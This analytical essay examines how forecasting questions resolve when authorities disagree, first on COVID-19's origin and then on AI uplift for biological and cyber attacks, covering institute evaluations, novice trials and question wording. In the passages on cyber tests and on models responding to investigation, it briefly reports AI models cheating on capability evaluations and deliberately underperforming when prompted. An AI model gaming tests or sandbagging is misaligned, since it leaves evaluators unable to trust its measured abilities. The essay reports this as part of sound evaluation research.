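The outcome of the bet depended on which agencies it listed. If Rees and Pinker had kept the threshold of two but listed intelligence agencies, Rees would have won in 2023, when the Energy Department joined the FBI in favoring a lab origin. The grounds would have been weak, since the department had low confidence in its view.

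### Five counting rules applied to the same record

A question writer could use any of the rules below to resolve whether US intelligence favours a laboratory origin. The numbers in brackets show how many elements favour a laboratory origin. The table leaves out the NIC because it is not an element.

| Counting rule | October 2021 | June 2023 | February 2025 | December 2026 | Same rule for a natural origin, all four dates |
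|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any element | Yes (1) | Yes (2) | Yes (3) | Yes (3) | Yes |
| Any element with at least moderate confidence | Yes (the FBI) | Yes, if the FBI's 2021 level still held | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | No, on the published levels |
| A majority of elements with a view | No (1 of 5) | No (2 of 6) | No (3 of 7) | No (3 of 7) | Yes |
| A majority of all 18 elements | No (1) | No (2) | No (3) | No (3) | No |
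| A joint statement by the community | No | No | No | No | No |

The answer in every row stays the same from 2021 to 2026. The Energy Department and the CIA made headlines when they moved to the laboratory side, but neither move would have changed how a question resolved under these rules. A forecaster who knew the agencies' positions in October 2021 and the counting rule could have answered correctly for the next five years by assuming nothing would change.

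However, the rules lead to different results. If one element's judgment is enough, both origins qualify. If that element must have at least moderate confidence, only a laboratory origin qualifies. If a majority of the elements with a view must agree, only a natural origin qualifies.

The "any element" rule makes Yes much easier to reach because one agency is enough. Suppose each of eight agencies had a 10 per cent chance of favouring a laboratory origin, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would favour it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. The chance that a majority (five or more) would favour it is only about one in 2,300.

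Real agencies read the same reports and one another's arguments, so their views are not independent. This makes a majority more likely than in this example, and a lone dissenter less likely. The two rules would still give very different probabilities, so a forecaster who gave roughly the same forecast for a majority question and an "any element" question would probably be making a serious mistake.

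Undecided elements matter most when the resolution rule counts only elements with a view. In February 2025, four elements favoured a natural origin, three favoured a laboratory origin and one was undecided. If the undecided element had joined the laboratory side, the count would have been tied at four each. If one of the natural-origin elements had switched sides instead, the laboratory side would have had a majority of four to three. If the question had also counted the NIC, that switch would have produced a four-four tie.

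An agency can also affect how such a question resolves by withdrawing its view. If one element that favored natural origin had decided the evidence was too thin to choose, the count would have been three to three. Natural origin would have lost its majority even though nobody had become more convinced of a laboratory leak.

When the rule requires a majority of all 18 elements, the ten that took no part in the published count affect the outcome. A majority is ten, so the answer would still have been No if all eight participating elements had agreed on a laboratory origin. Adding the NIC as a stand-in for ODNI would bring the total to nine, which is only half. A Yes was impossible unless elements that had never published a view started to do so.

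News reports have sometimes treated these silent elements as undecided. In May 2021, the Washington Examiner's *Spy office confirms at least one intelligence agency is leaning toward COVID* described one of the 18 agencies as leaning toward a laboratory origin, two toward a natural origin and "the vast majority" as undecided. If only eight elements had examined the question, five were undecided and the other ten had no reason to have a view. The Coast Guard's intelligence office, for example, may never have been asked.

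The moderate-confidence rule depends on the FBI's label, which nobody has publicly updated since 2021, so a strict moderator might refuse to answer Yes for any later date.

Requiring a joint statement from the intelligence community seems the safest rule, because the community has never issued one that favours either origin. But a moderator would have to distinguish a joint statement from other official claims. The White House presents a laboratory leak as the true origin, and ODNI's press release of June 2026 blamed research in Wuhan for the pandemic, but neither is a coordinated assessment by the agencies. The press release could also confuse a count of agencies, because ODNI is one of the community's 18 elements. Someone could cite the release to count ODNI on the laboratory side, and someone else could cite the NIC, which is part of ODNI, to count it on the natural-origin side.

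### Other authorities

Naming a different authority would have removed some of these difficulties and introduced others. The WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, an obvious candidate, had 27 independent members and studied the origin for more than three years. It published a preliminary report in June 2022 and its full assessment in June 2025.

In *COVID's origins*, a 2026 Nature article, 23 of the 27 original members of the WHO's advisory group on the pandemic's origins wrote that most of the peer-reviewed scientific evidence in their 2025 report supported an animal origin. But on the day the report came out, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, emphasised that "all hypotheses must remain on the table, including zoonotic spillover and lab leak". A trader pasted his statement into the comments on Manifold's *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?*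 The WHO added that countries had not provided much of the information needed to evaluate the hypotheses.

Both statements can be true, since most of the available evidence can favor one origin while important evidence is missing. A forecasting question on whether the group would call a laboratory origin more likely would clearly have resolved No. For a question on whether the WHO would conclude that the virus came from an animal, a moderator would have had to choose between the group's assessment of the literature and the director-general's refusal to rule anything out.

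A panel can also describe the evidence without stating a probability. The statement that "most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports" an animal origin is about published research and doesn't imply any particular probability. A reader who thought China had suppressed the most important evidence could accept that statement and still favour a laboratory origin.

A deadline of December 2024, as in the Rees and Pinker bet, would also have been a problem, because the full assessment came six months later and a moderator would have had to rely on the preliminary report alone.

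Die Zeit and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported in March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80 to 95 per cent in 2020, and that the German government had kept the estimate secret. That range matches "very likely" in the American directive. A numerical estimate like this would have avoided any argument about what "conclude" or "most likely" means.

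The BND had apparently favoured a laboratory origin since 2020, but nobody outside the German government could have used its assessment for almost five years. A question asking whether the BND would publicly favour a laboratory origin by the end of 2024 would have resolved No. After newspapers reported the assessment, the answer to a similar question would have depended on whether its criteria accepted journalists' accounts of a secret document. The Energy Department's change of position raised the same difficulty in 2023, but official confirmation came after 117 days.

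Relying on the BND's figure alone would also have given forecasters a false impression of agreement, because it doesn't show that other services looked at similar evidence and leaned the other way. A question that named only the FBI would have resolved just as clearly, and one that named only one of the four natural-origin agencies would have resolved the opposite way.

Forecasting questions can also be resolved by what scientific journals publish. Manifold's *Date first peer reviewed manuscript in Cell, Nature, or Science concludes SARS2* is a market on when one of those three journals will first publish a peer-reviewed paper whose authors put a laboratory origin above 50 per cent. The market's creator calls it the most objective question they could come up with. The criterion is easier to check than what an agency believes, but it works like the "any element" rule because a single paper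 is enough, regardless of how many natural-origin papers the same journals publish.

### Scoring forecasters on what the crowd will believe

Forecasting sites have also tried methods that don't need an official verdict. In June 2021, Foretell, a site later renamed INFER, ran an experiment with two linked questions, which RAND now archives.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *[Experimental] Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* (2021) asked people for their honest probability, and the site never scored their answers. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *[Experimental] What will be the consensus crowd forecast on October 1, 2021* (2021) asked the same community to predict the average answer to the first question. Forecasters spread their probability over ten brackets, from 0–10 per cent to 90–100 per cent, and the site scored them on how much they put on the correct one.

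This is a form of reciprocal scoring, which treats a crowd's consensus as the truth when nobody can learn the real answer. The site credited the idea to then-forthcoming work by Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The hope is that people who expect others to think carefully will score best by doing the same, because they will then reach similar conclusions.

On 1 October the crowd's average probability of a laboratory origin was 35.23 per cent, so the scored question resolved to the 30–40 per cent bracket. The 99 people who forecast on that question had together given this bracket a 64 per cent probability and the next one up 13 per cent.

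The forecasters did well, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from insight into the evidence. The site displayed the crowd's average on the unscored question throughout, so near the deadline a forecaster could guess that the current figure wouldn't move much. Even someone who was 80 per cent sure of a laboratory leak would have had to bet on the 30–40 per cent bracket to score well. They could give their own opinion only on the unscored question, which didn't reward them for taking care.

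The site warned that people could cheat, because the same forecasters could influence the answer they were predicting. Suppose 50 forecasts average 35.2 per cent, and three of the forecasters believe 20 per cent but enter 100 per cent instead. They add 240 points to the total, which raises the average to exactly 40 per cent. Under the site's rules that falls in the 40–50 per cent bracket, so the three would win if they had bet on it.

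The site counted only the most recent 68 per cent of forecasts, so anyone trying to cheat would do best to forecast late. It asked forecasters not to cheat and reserved the right to exclude forecasts that staff thought were made in bad faith. This safeguard is reasonable, but it requires staff to judge which forecasts are sincere, even though a person who honestly thinks a laboratory leak is certain looks the same as one who is trying to move the average.

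A day after the questions opened, the site clarified what counted as a laboratory origin. The laboratory didn't have to have created the virus, but an employee infected by an animal during fieldwork would not count. ODNI would count that case, so the crowd's 35 per cent is based on a slightly narrower definition than the agencies used.

### Polling a panel, or choosing judges

A separate panel is harder to manipulate than a crowd that scores itself. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports a survey of 54 "superforecasters", who had ranked in the top 1 or 2 per cent of forecasters in a large US government research project or on Good Judgment Open. They debated the pandemic's origin from December 2023 to February 2024 and wrote more than 750 comments. On average, they put the probability of a natural origin at 74 per cent, a research-related accident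 at 25 per cent and anything else at 1 per cent.

The forecasters' average probability of a natural origin changed very little in the end. It began at 73 per cent, fell to 67 per cent after the client who commissioned the survey sent questions and a reading list covering both sides, and recovered as the forecasters went back to the genetic studies and the history of earlier outbreaks. They mostly agreed about how often viruses jump from animals to people, but disagreed about whether Chinese officials had acted like people hiding an accident or like any authoritarian government in a crisis.

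Ten of the 54 panel members thought an accident was the most likely cause, and Good Judgment found that the forecasts had settled into two clusters. The average of 74 per cent therefore obscures a split much like the one between the agencies. Because each panel member gave a number, Good Judgment could average the forecasts without deciding whether one dissenter or a majority should determine the answer. The agencies, however, publish only which origin they think more likely, and no formula can turn those judgments into an average probability.

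In August 2026, Scott Alexander revealed in *Open Thread 446* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that about two years earlier he had bet that new evidence would not lead superforecasters to favour a laboratory leak. In the latest poll, superforecasters still favoured a natural origin at about the same rate, and he won $250,000. Peter Miller, who had argued publicly for a natural origin, won a similar amount. Their opponents have stayed anonymous.

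Alexander kept the terms secret until the bet was over, to avoid biasing the result. That prevents the kind of cheating Foretell had worried about, unless the panel members heard of the bet some other way. He also admitted that he relied at least as much on a general rule as on the evidence about the virus. The rule was that decisive evidence rarely turns up four to six years after an event, and people rarely change their minds without it. The bet therefore depended partly on how unwilling the panel members were to change their minds, which he judged correctly.

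Miller had earlier debated Rootclaim, a company that argued for a laboratory origin. The two sides agreed on two judges beforehand, and the loser owed $50,000 for each judge the other side convinced. The debate lasted about 17 hours, and both judges decided for a natural origin. This procedure guarantees an answer by a known date and lets each side reject a judge it thinks is biased. But the answer is still the opinion of two people, and a different pair might have decided otherwise.

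### A market that may never close

Manifold's market on whether the virus came from a laboratory has a single judge and no deadline. Under the criteria listed on Manifold, the market's creator, Isaac King, will resolve it only when he has examined the notable evidence on both sides, is at least 98 per cent confident, and thinks further relevant evidence is unlikely to appear soon. He expects this to take many years. If he never becomes that confident, the market will stay open indefinitely.

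King has promised not to bet in the market and to consult the community before he decides. He gives human-caused climate change as an example of a claim with enough evidence for him to decide, despite a few remaining doubts. A low-confidence intelligence judgment would fall far short of that standard.

His definition of a laboratory origin, like Foretell's, excludes a worker infected while collecting samples in the wild. It includes a worker infected later by a sample that was supposed to be contained. Good Judgment's survey counted both cases as research accidents. The survey's 25 per cent and Manifold's price are therefore estimates for slightly different events, although the effect is probably small.

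The price fell from 46 per cent in mid-2025 to 27 per cent in early 2026 and 25 per cent later that year. No US agency announced a change of position during that time, so the traders must have been responding to something else. They had reacted to unofficial events before, with the price falling 13 points when the Rootclaim debate was released and 12 points when Alexander published his article about it.

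In a market that may never resolve, traders can also do better by guessing what other traders will soon pay than by guessing the true answer. Someone who buys Yes shares at 25 per cent normally profits if the answer turns out to be Yes, but here that payout may be decades away. Manifold lends traders back their play money after a few months, which softens the problem but doesn't give them a reason to care about the true answer in the meantime.

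Metaculus then asked forecasters about the price in *Will the Manifold market "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?" be higher* (2025). The answer would be Yes if the price stayed above 68 per cent or below 28 per cent for most of the last week of 2025. The question attracted 847 forecasters, more than any of the four questions about official bodies. Their combined forecast was 30 per cent, but individual forecasts varied widely.

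Metaculus annulled the question and gave no reason in its listing. It appears to have done so before the last week of December, so a dispute about that week's price can't be the reason. The price in early 2026 was 27 per cent, just under the lower threshold, which suggests the result might have been close.

A question like this one can be resolved without anyone deciding where the virus came from or what an agency meant by "most likely". But forecasters could interfere with the result, since anyone with enough play money could push the price across a threshold by trading on Manifold. No evidence links this weakness to the annulment, whose cause remains unknown.

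## Who judges AI uplift, and how those bodies have disagreed, 2023 to 2026

Anyone who writes a forecasting question about AI uplift can choose among several authorities. A British and an American government institute both test AI models. The US National Academies, the research organisation RAND and the companies that build the models have all published on the subject, and the International AI Safety Report, written by an expert panel, also covers it. These bodies have studied different models, tasks and people, so their conclusions are harder to count than the intelligence agencies' positions on COVID-19.

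### What each body has concluded

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes a direct measurement of biological uplift. When non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for a virology task, those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet. As of late October 2026, the institute's blog lists no newer biology trial with non-experts.

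UK AISI reported in July 2026 that two models it tested that April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in cyberattack ability since its testing began.

Its American counterpart, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Chinese model "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Anyone can download an open-weight model's internal parameters. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

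The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a report on AI and biosecurity in March 2025. The report mostly covered specialised biological design tools, and it concluded that no existing tool could design a wholly new virus. This doesn't contradict UK AISI's conclusion, because a chatbot could still help a novice with an existing virus.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 came out on 3 February. More than 100 independent experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They reviewed existing evidence and ran no trials. They found that criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in cyber operations, but were uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They also noted that several developers had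 added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The developers also speak through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) described two risks that experts had raised in conversation: AI systems "may substantially lower barriers to entry" for advanced biological work, and they may increase the worst harm an attacker could do.

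| Body | Date | Conclusion | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, biology | December 2025 | AI helped non-experts write feasible protocols | A measured effect with a confidence interval |
| UK AISI, cyber | July 2026 | Two models showed unusually large jumps in ability | A firm statement about capability |
| CAISI, cyber | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 is similar to a US model from February | A firm comparison between models |
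| National Academies, biology | March 2025 | No existing tool could design a wholly new virus | A firm statement about a narrow subject |
| International AI Safety Report, cyber | February 2026 | Attackers use AI; the balance with defenders is uncertain | Firm on use, undecided on the balance |
| Frontier Model Forum, biology | July 2026 | AI may lower barriers to entry | A possibility, with no probability |

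Only the first row compares people who had AI with people who did not. A moderator could use that row to answer Yes to the question of whether "a government body has found that AI provides uplift". Answering Yes from the other rows would require arguing that a more capable model, or an attacker's use of one, counts as uplift.

### RAND's two answers

RAND has published both a reassuring study and an alarming one. In January 2024 its researchers reported on a red-team exercise in which small teams played attackers planning a large biological attack. Some teams had a chatbot and the internet, and others had only the internet. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans.

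In 2025 two other RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, concluded that current models already increased the risk from biological weapons. They argued that earlier assessments had overestimated how much an attacker depends on hands-on knowledge that nobody can put into words. They also questioned three newer models about a demanding laboratory task and judged their guidance accurate.

Both conclusions could be right. The teams in the 2024 study used models from 2023, while Brent and McKelvey studied models from 2024. The 2024 study also had a comparison group, so it could detect a large enough uplift, but it compared so few teams that it could easily have missed a modest one. Brent and McKelvey's results show that a model can give good instructions. Without a comparison group, they don't show how many people would need those instructions to succeed.

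"RAND" is therefore an awkward authority to name in a question. Different people wrote the two papers, and the organisation did not vote on either. A question on whether RAND had found an increased biological risk would have resolved No in 2024. It could have resolved Yes after the second paper, although nobody at RAND had repeated the first experiment and got a different answer.

RAND researchers have also run a trial on cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recommended that AI companies and threat analysts build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. The database would help connect laboratory results to real attacks, but a correlation would not show what the attackers could have done without AI.

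### Trials with novices

Controlled trials of AI with inexperienced people, published in late 2025 and early 2026, point in different directions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, released in February 2026, compared novices who could use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet. The participants worked at a computer on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate.

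The same month, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they had given 153 novices a series of practical tasks, again with either LLMs or only the internet. Hardly anyone in either group finished the core series, and the group with LLMs did slightly worse.

| Study | What participants had to do | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
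|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 exercise | Plan an attack on paper | No significant difference |
| UK AISI | Write a laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Solve problems at a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Carry out laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6%; no significant difference |

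The two large effects come from written work, and the laboratory trial found none, as one would expect if doing the work is harder than knowing how. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. It also warns that such studies are hard to run well and can take months.

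But the laboratory trial is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 with LLMs and five out of 76 without. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, so that ten people finished instead of five, the difference would not have been significant by the usual statistical test. Hong and colleagues did find signs of a smaller benefit. Participants with LLMs tended to get further through the individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty ranged from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62 times.

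The answer to a question about uplift could depend on its threshold for Yes. The computer-based study qualifies whether the threshold is a statistically significant improvement or at least a doubling of performance. The laboratory trial did not find a statistically significant improvement, and its best estimate is less than a doubling, though its results don't rule one out.

A large relative increase in risk can be a small absolute one. Suppose an attacker needs both a sound protocol and the skill to carry it out. Without AI, 20 per cent of novices can produce the protocol and 5 per cent have the skill. If the two are independent, 1 per cent meet both requirements. If AI raises the first figure to 54 per cent without changing the second, 2.7 per cent meet both. One writer could report that the risk nearly tripled, and another that it rose by 1.7 percentage points.

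(The jump from 20 to 54 per cent in this example is what UK AISI's odds figure would imply, if 20 per cent had succeeded with only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Odds of 20 to 80 become 94 to 80 when multiplied by 4.7, and that is a probability of 54 per cent.)

Transformer, a publication about AI, converted UK AISI's figure into "almost five times more likely" in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In the example above, novices with AI would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, and the multiple would be even smaller if more people could do the task unaided. Transformer also wrote that the institute had tested the capability in a real laboratory, but UK AISI had scored protocols on a ten-point scale and checked only selected ones in a laboratory. These errors resemble the omission of the Energy Department's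 confidence level from headlines. A question that accepts "credible media reports" would have accepted Transformer's errors too.

Transformer also quotes the institute's finding, from internal studies, that novices with access to an LLM can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The claim would also be true of the trial by Hong and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because "can succeed" requires only that some people did, and four of the trial's participants with LLMs finished the core series. Readers can't tell from the claim how many novices would have succeeded without AI.

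### The choice of comparison

Most of these studies compare AI with the internet alone, but other comparisons would give different answers. In the computer-based study, novices with LLMs beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. This doesn't show that AI removes the experts' advantage when both groups have it.

The LLMs working alone also often did better than novices using them. The novices evidently missed some of the help available, so the measured uplift depended partly on how well they used the models, and a more practised group might have gained more. As AI agents do more of the work, the user's skill may matter less, and a trial of people asking a chatbot for advice would then underestimate what an attacker could do.

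Safeguards also affect what a trial measures. In the same study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' restrictions. Removing the restrictions lets a trial measure what the model could contribute, rather than what an ordinary user can get with them in place.

In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials about the problems they face. The solutions they recorded include standard task libraries, and systems that track which version of a test and model researchers used. Both would make it easier to tell whether two studies disagree about AI or merely tested different things.

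NIST is developing an official American method for judging AI uplift. On 24 November 2026, it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* and asked for comments on the draft guidance until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI.) NIST may change its definition of uplift before the final version, which could affect any question that relies on that definition.

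### Cyber tests without a comparison group

Government tests of cyber ability usually involve no human participants. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes their methods in unusual detail.

One test had 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

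In the other test, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They added that the simulation had no active defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the end.

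This is good evidence of capability, and it makes uplift plausible, because a person who could never put 20 hours of expert work into an attack could now ask a model to try. The amount of uplift depends on what the person already had. Kimi K3 might offer a great deal compared with having no AI, but it averaged six more steps than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. A strict reading of "beyond other available tools" would favour the comparison with GLM-5.2. Under that reading, a series of new models could each provide only a little uplift while together transforming what an amateur could do.

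The institutes tested the US models with their safeguards switched off to find their maximum ability, but the public versions have safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. So the models may rank differently by capability than by how much they actually help an attacker.

UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computation an agent may use changes the agent's measured ability and how fast the field appears to advance. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Two careful laboratories could therefore get different scores from the same model if one set a lower limit or was better at detecting cheating.

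### A precaution is not a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold at which its safety policy requires these protections, though it had not established that the model had done so. In one of its trials, participants using the model scored an average of 63 per cent on a written plan, against 25 per cent for participants with only the internet. Two months later OpenAI applied stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, saying it did not have definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

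These are decisions about what to do, and a developer can reasonably act on a risk it thinks is unlikely. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is over the threshold. It would lose 5 units, in money and annoyed customers, by adding safeguards, and 100 by releasing a dangerous model without them. The expected loss without safeguards is 20 per cent of 100, or 20 units, so the company should activate them even though it thinks the model is probably safe. With these numbers, it should activate safeguards whenever the probability is above 5 per cent.

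An outsider who sees the company activate its safeguards learns only that it put the probability of dangerous uplift above 5 per cent. A finding that the model "most likely" provides such uplift would require a probability above 50 per cent. The FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA went further than the developers, because each said which origin of COVID-19 it thought more likely. In 2025 the developers were closer to an undecided agency that still recommends better laboratory safety.

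A company that leaves safeguards off does not necessarily consider its model harmless either. It might expect some other defence to work or fear losing customers. Developers also judge their own products, and they can have reasons both to play down a danger that would add to their costs and to advertise a model's power.

The International AI Safety Report accurately conveyed the developers' uncertainty, writing that they "could not exclude" the possibility that their models might help novices. A later writer could easily shorten this to "developers found that their models help novices build weapons" and cite an international panel of more than 100 experts. A moderator would have to check the companies' own statements to see that neither the companies nor the panel had found this.

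### Two institutes and their names

Both government institutes began as AI Safety Institutes and dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the American one as CAISI.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered the term "artificial intelligence" changed to "super intelligence", as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. By November CAISI, which had held its name for a little over a year, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

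| Institute | Mission before 2025 | Mission afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| British | Minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI | Equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI |
| American | Advance the science of AI safety, covering national security, public safety and individual rights | Act as industry's main contact in government; run voluntary tests for "demonstrable risks"; compare US and foreign systems; resist burdensome foreign regulation |

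The British institute's mission changed less than its name. When the government announced the new name, it said the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year. The institute still studies how chatbots affect their users and publishes evaluations of American models, including GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

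The American mission changed more, although it still covered biological and cyber risks. The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page in late 2026 are nearly the same as those the Commerce Department set in 2025, which SSTI reprinted, except that "SI" replaces "AI". The first renaming therefore affected the work much more than the second.

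A centre told to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks may be slower than a company to announce that it cannot rule out uplift. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results, but the model assessments that NIST lists since the 2025 renaming are of Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The centre still tests American models, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release. Anyone asking whether the centre will publicly report dangerous uplift from an American model should allow for the possibility that it will find some and tell only the company and other officials.

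It is harder to establish whether politics has changed any conclusion on uplift. No such change appears in either institute's published assessments, but it probably would not appear there. The disputed edits to the CIA's draft on COVID-19 became public about three years later, through a whistleblower. An institute that answers to a minister or a commerce secretary is open to similar pressure, and the American one has a stated duty to promote its country's industry.

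Renaming can also mislead people who consult the record. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credits CAISI with founding an international network of testing bodies in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name. The network has also dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its title. A question written in 2024 about "the US AI Safety Institute" would have needed a successor clause twice by the end of 2026. Someone searching for the institute's verdicts on "AI uplift" would now have to search for "SI-driven uplift" as well.

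### How far the comparison with COVID-19 holds

Researchers can measure AI uplift repeatedly, which gives the bodies that judge it a great advantage over the agencies that assessed COVID-19's origin. If researchers doubt a trial, they can repeat it with more people, another task or a newer model. Nobody can rerun the autumn of 2019 in Wuhan, and some of the evidence from that time has probably been lost.

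Repeated testing has already produced some agreement. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI found the same on its narrow cyber tasks, but on another measure the model matched the older Claude Opus 4.5. That puts the Chinese model about four or seven months behind, depending on the test. The two governments' testers could trace this difference to their tests, whereas the intelligence agencies in 2021 had to argue about how to weigh ambiguous reports.

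Evaluators can also publish their methods. Carnegie Mellon University developed the test of browser flaws and made it public, so anyone with the model and enough computing power could check the institutes' figures for Kimi K3, whereas no one outside government can check the Energy Department's view of the pandemic's origin.

Much of the evidence on uplift is nonetheless secret. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had until then mostly shared results within government and with AI companies. Preventing misuse is at least as good a reason for secrecy as ODNI's, but the public again gets only a conclusion and part of the reasoning.

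Both kinds of assessment also depend on access that others can withhold. China controlled the patient records and laboratory data that the intelligence agencies wanted. AI companies control their closed models, and an institute needs a company's cooperation to test one before release or without safeguards. The American testing agreements are voluntary. Governments do not need the developer's cooperation to test models that anyone can download.

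Unlike viruses, AI models can also sometimes respond to being investigated. UK AISI found that some models could deliberately underperform when its testers told them to, though as of December 2025 it had no evidence that they did so unprompted. A low score may therefore need more scrutiny than a missing animal sample did.

Judgments of AI uplift also go out of date quickly, because uplift itself changes. When the CIA moved from undecided to favoring a laboratory origin for the virus, the event it was judging had not changed. By contrast, UK AISI was judging a moving trend. In its December 2025 report, which covered models released up to October, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026 it wrote that the length was doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Both statements could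 have been correct when UK AISI made them, so a body that reports little uplift one year and a lot the next may not have changed its mind.

So two bodies that appear to disagree may have written at different times. The intelligence agencies disagreed about one event after reading much the same material. RAND's two papers, the computer-based study and the laboratory trial cover different models and tasks, so counting them as votes for and against uplift would combine answers to different questions.

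Repeating the trials also cannot show how much a better protocol, or getting six steps further into a simulated network, would help a real attacker. Experts who start from different assumptions about how attacks fail can disagree about this, much as the intelligence agencies disagreed about COVID-19's origin. If a real attack occurred, investigators would again be studying a single past event, quite possibly with some of the evidence missing.

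## Wording AI uplift questions for authorities that split, hedge or change

Someone could easily ask forecasters today, "Will government experts conclude by the end of 2027 that AI gives meaningful uplift to biological attackers?" This question has most of the faults of the earlier questions about COVID-19's origin, even though it has a deadline and an important subject, and most readers would think they understood it.

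Metaculus uses one of those earlier questions as a bad example in its checklist for approving new ones. The question asked whether any federal body would conclude that the virus came from a laboratory in Hubei, and resolved as Ambiguous. According to the checklist, people under great pressure to make a statement often use vague or softened words, and even broad criteria frequently lead to polarised arguments. Metaculus therefore advises against questions that depend on someone using particular words, unless the terms are formal or well defined.

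A strict moderator would reject the uplift draft for the same reason. But a question about what official bodies will conclude has to depend on their words, so the solution is to define which words count.

### Six cases that the draft can't settle

| What happens in 2027 | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|
| The British institute finds uplift and the American one finds none | Whether one body is enough |
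| A body writes that it "cannot rule out" uplift | Whether a precaution is a conclusion |
| A newspaper reports a secret finding of uplift | Whether a finding counts before anyone publishes it |
| A body finds uplift in March and withdraws the finding in October | Whether the experts must still hold the view at the deadline |
| A government renames or reorganises its institute | Whether the new organisation's staff are still "government experts" |
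| A minister calls the institute's report wrong | Who speaks for the government |

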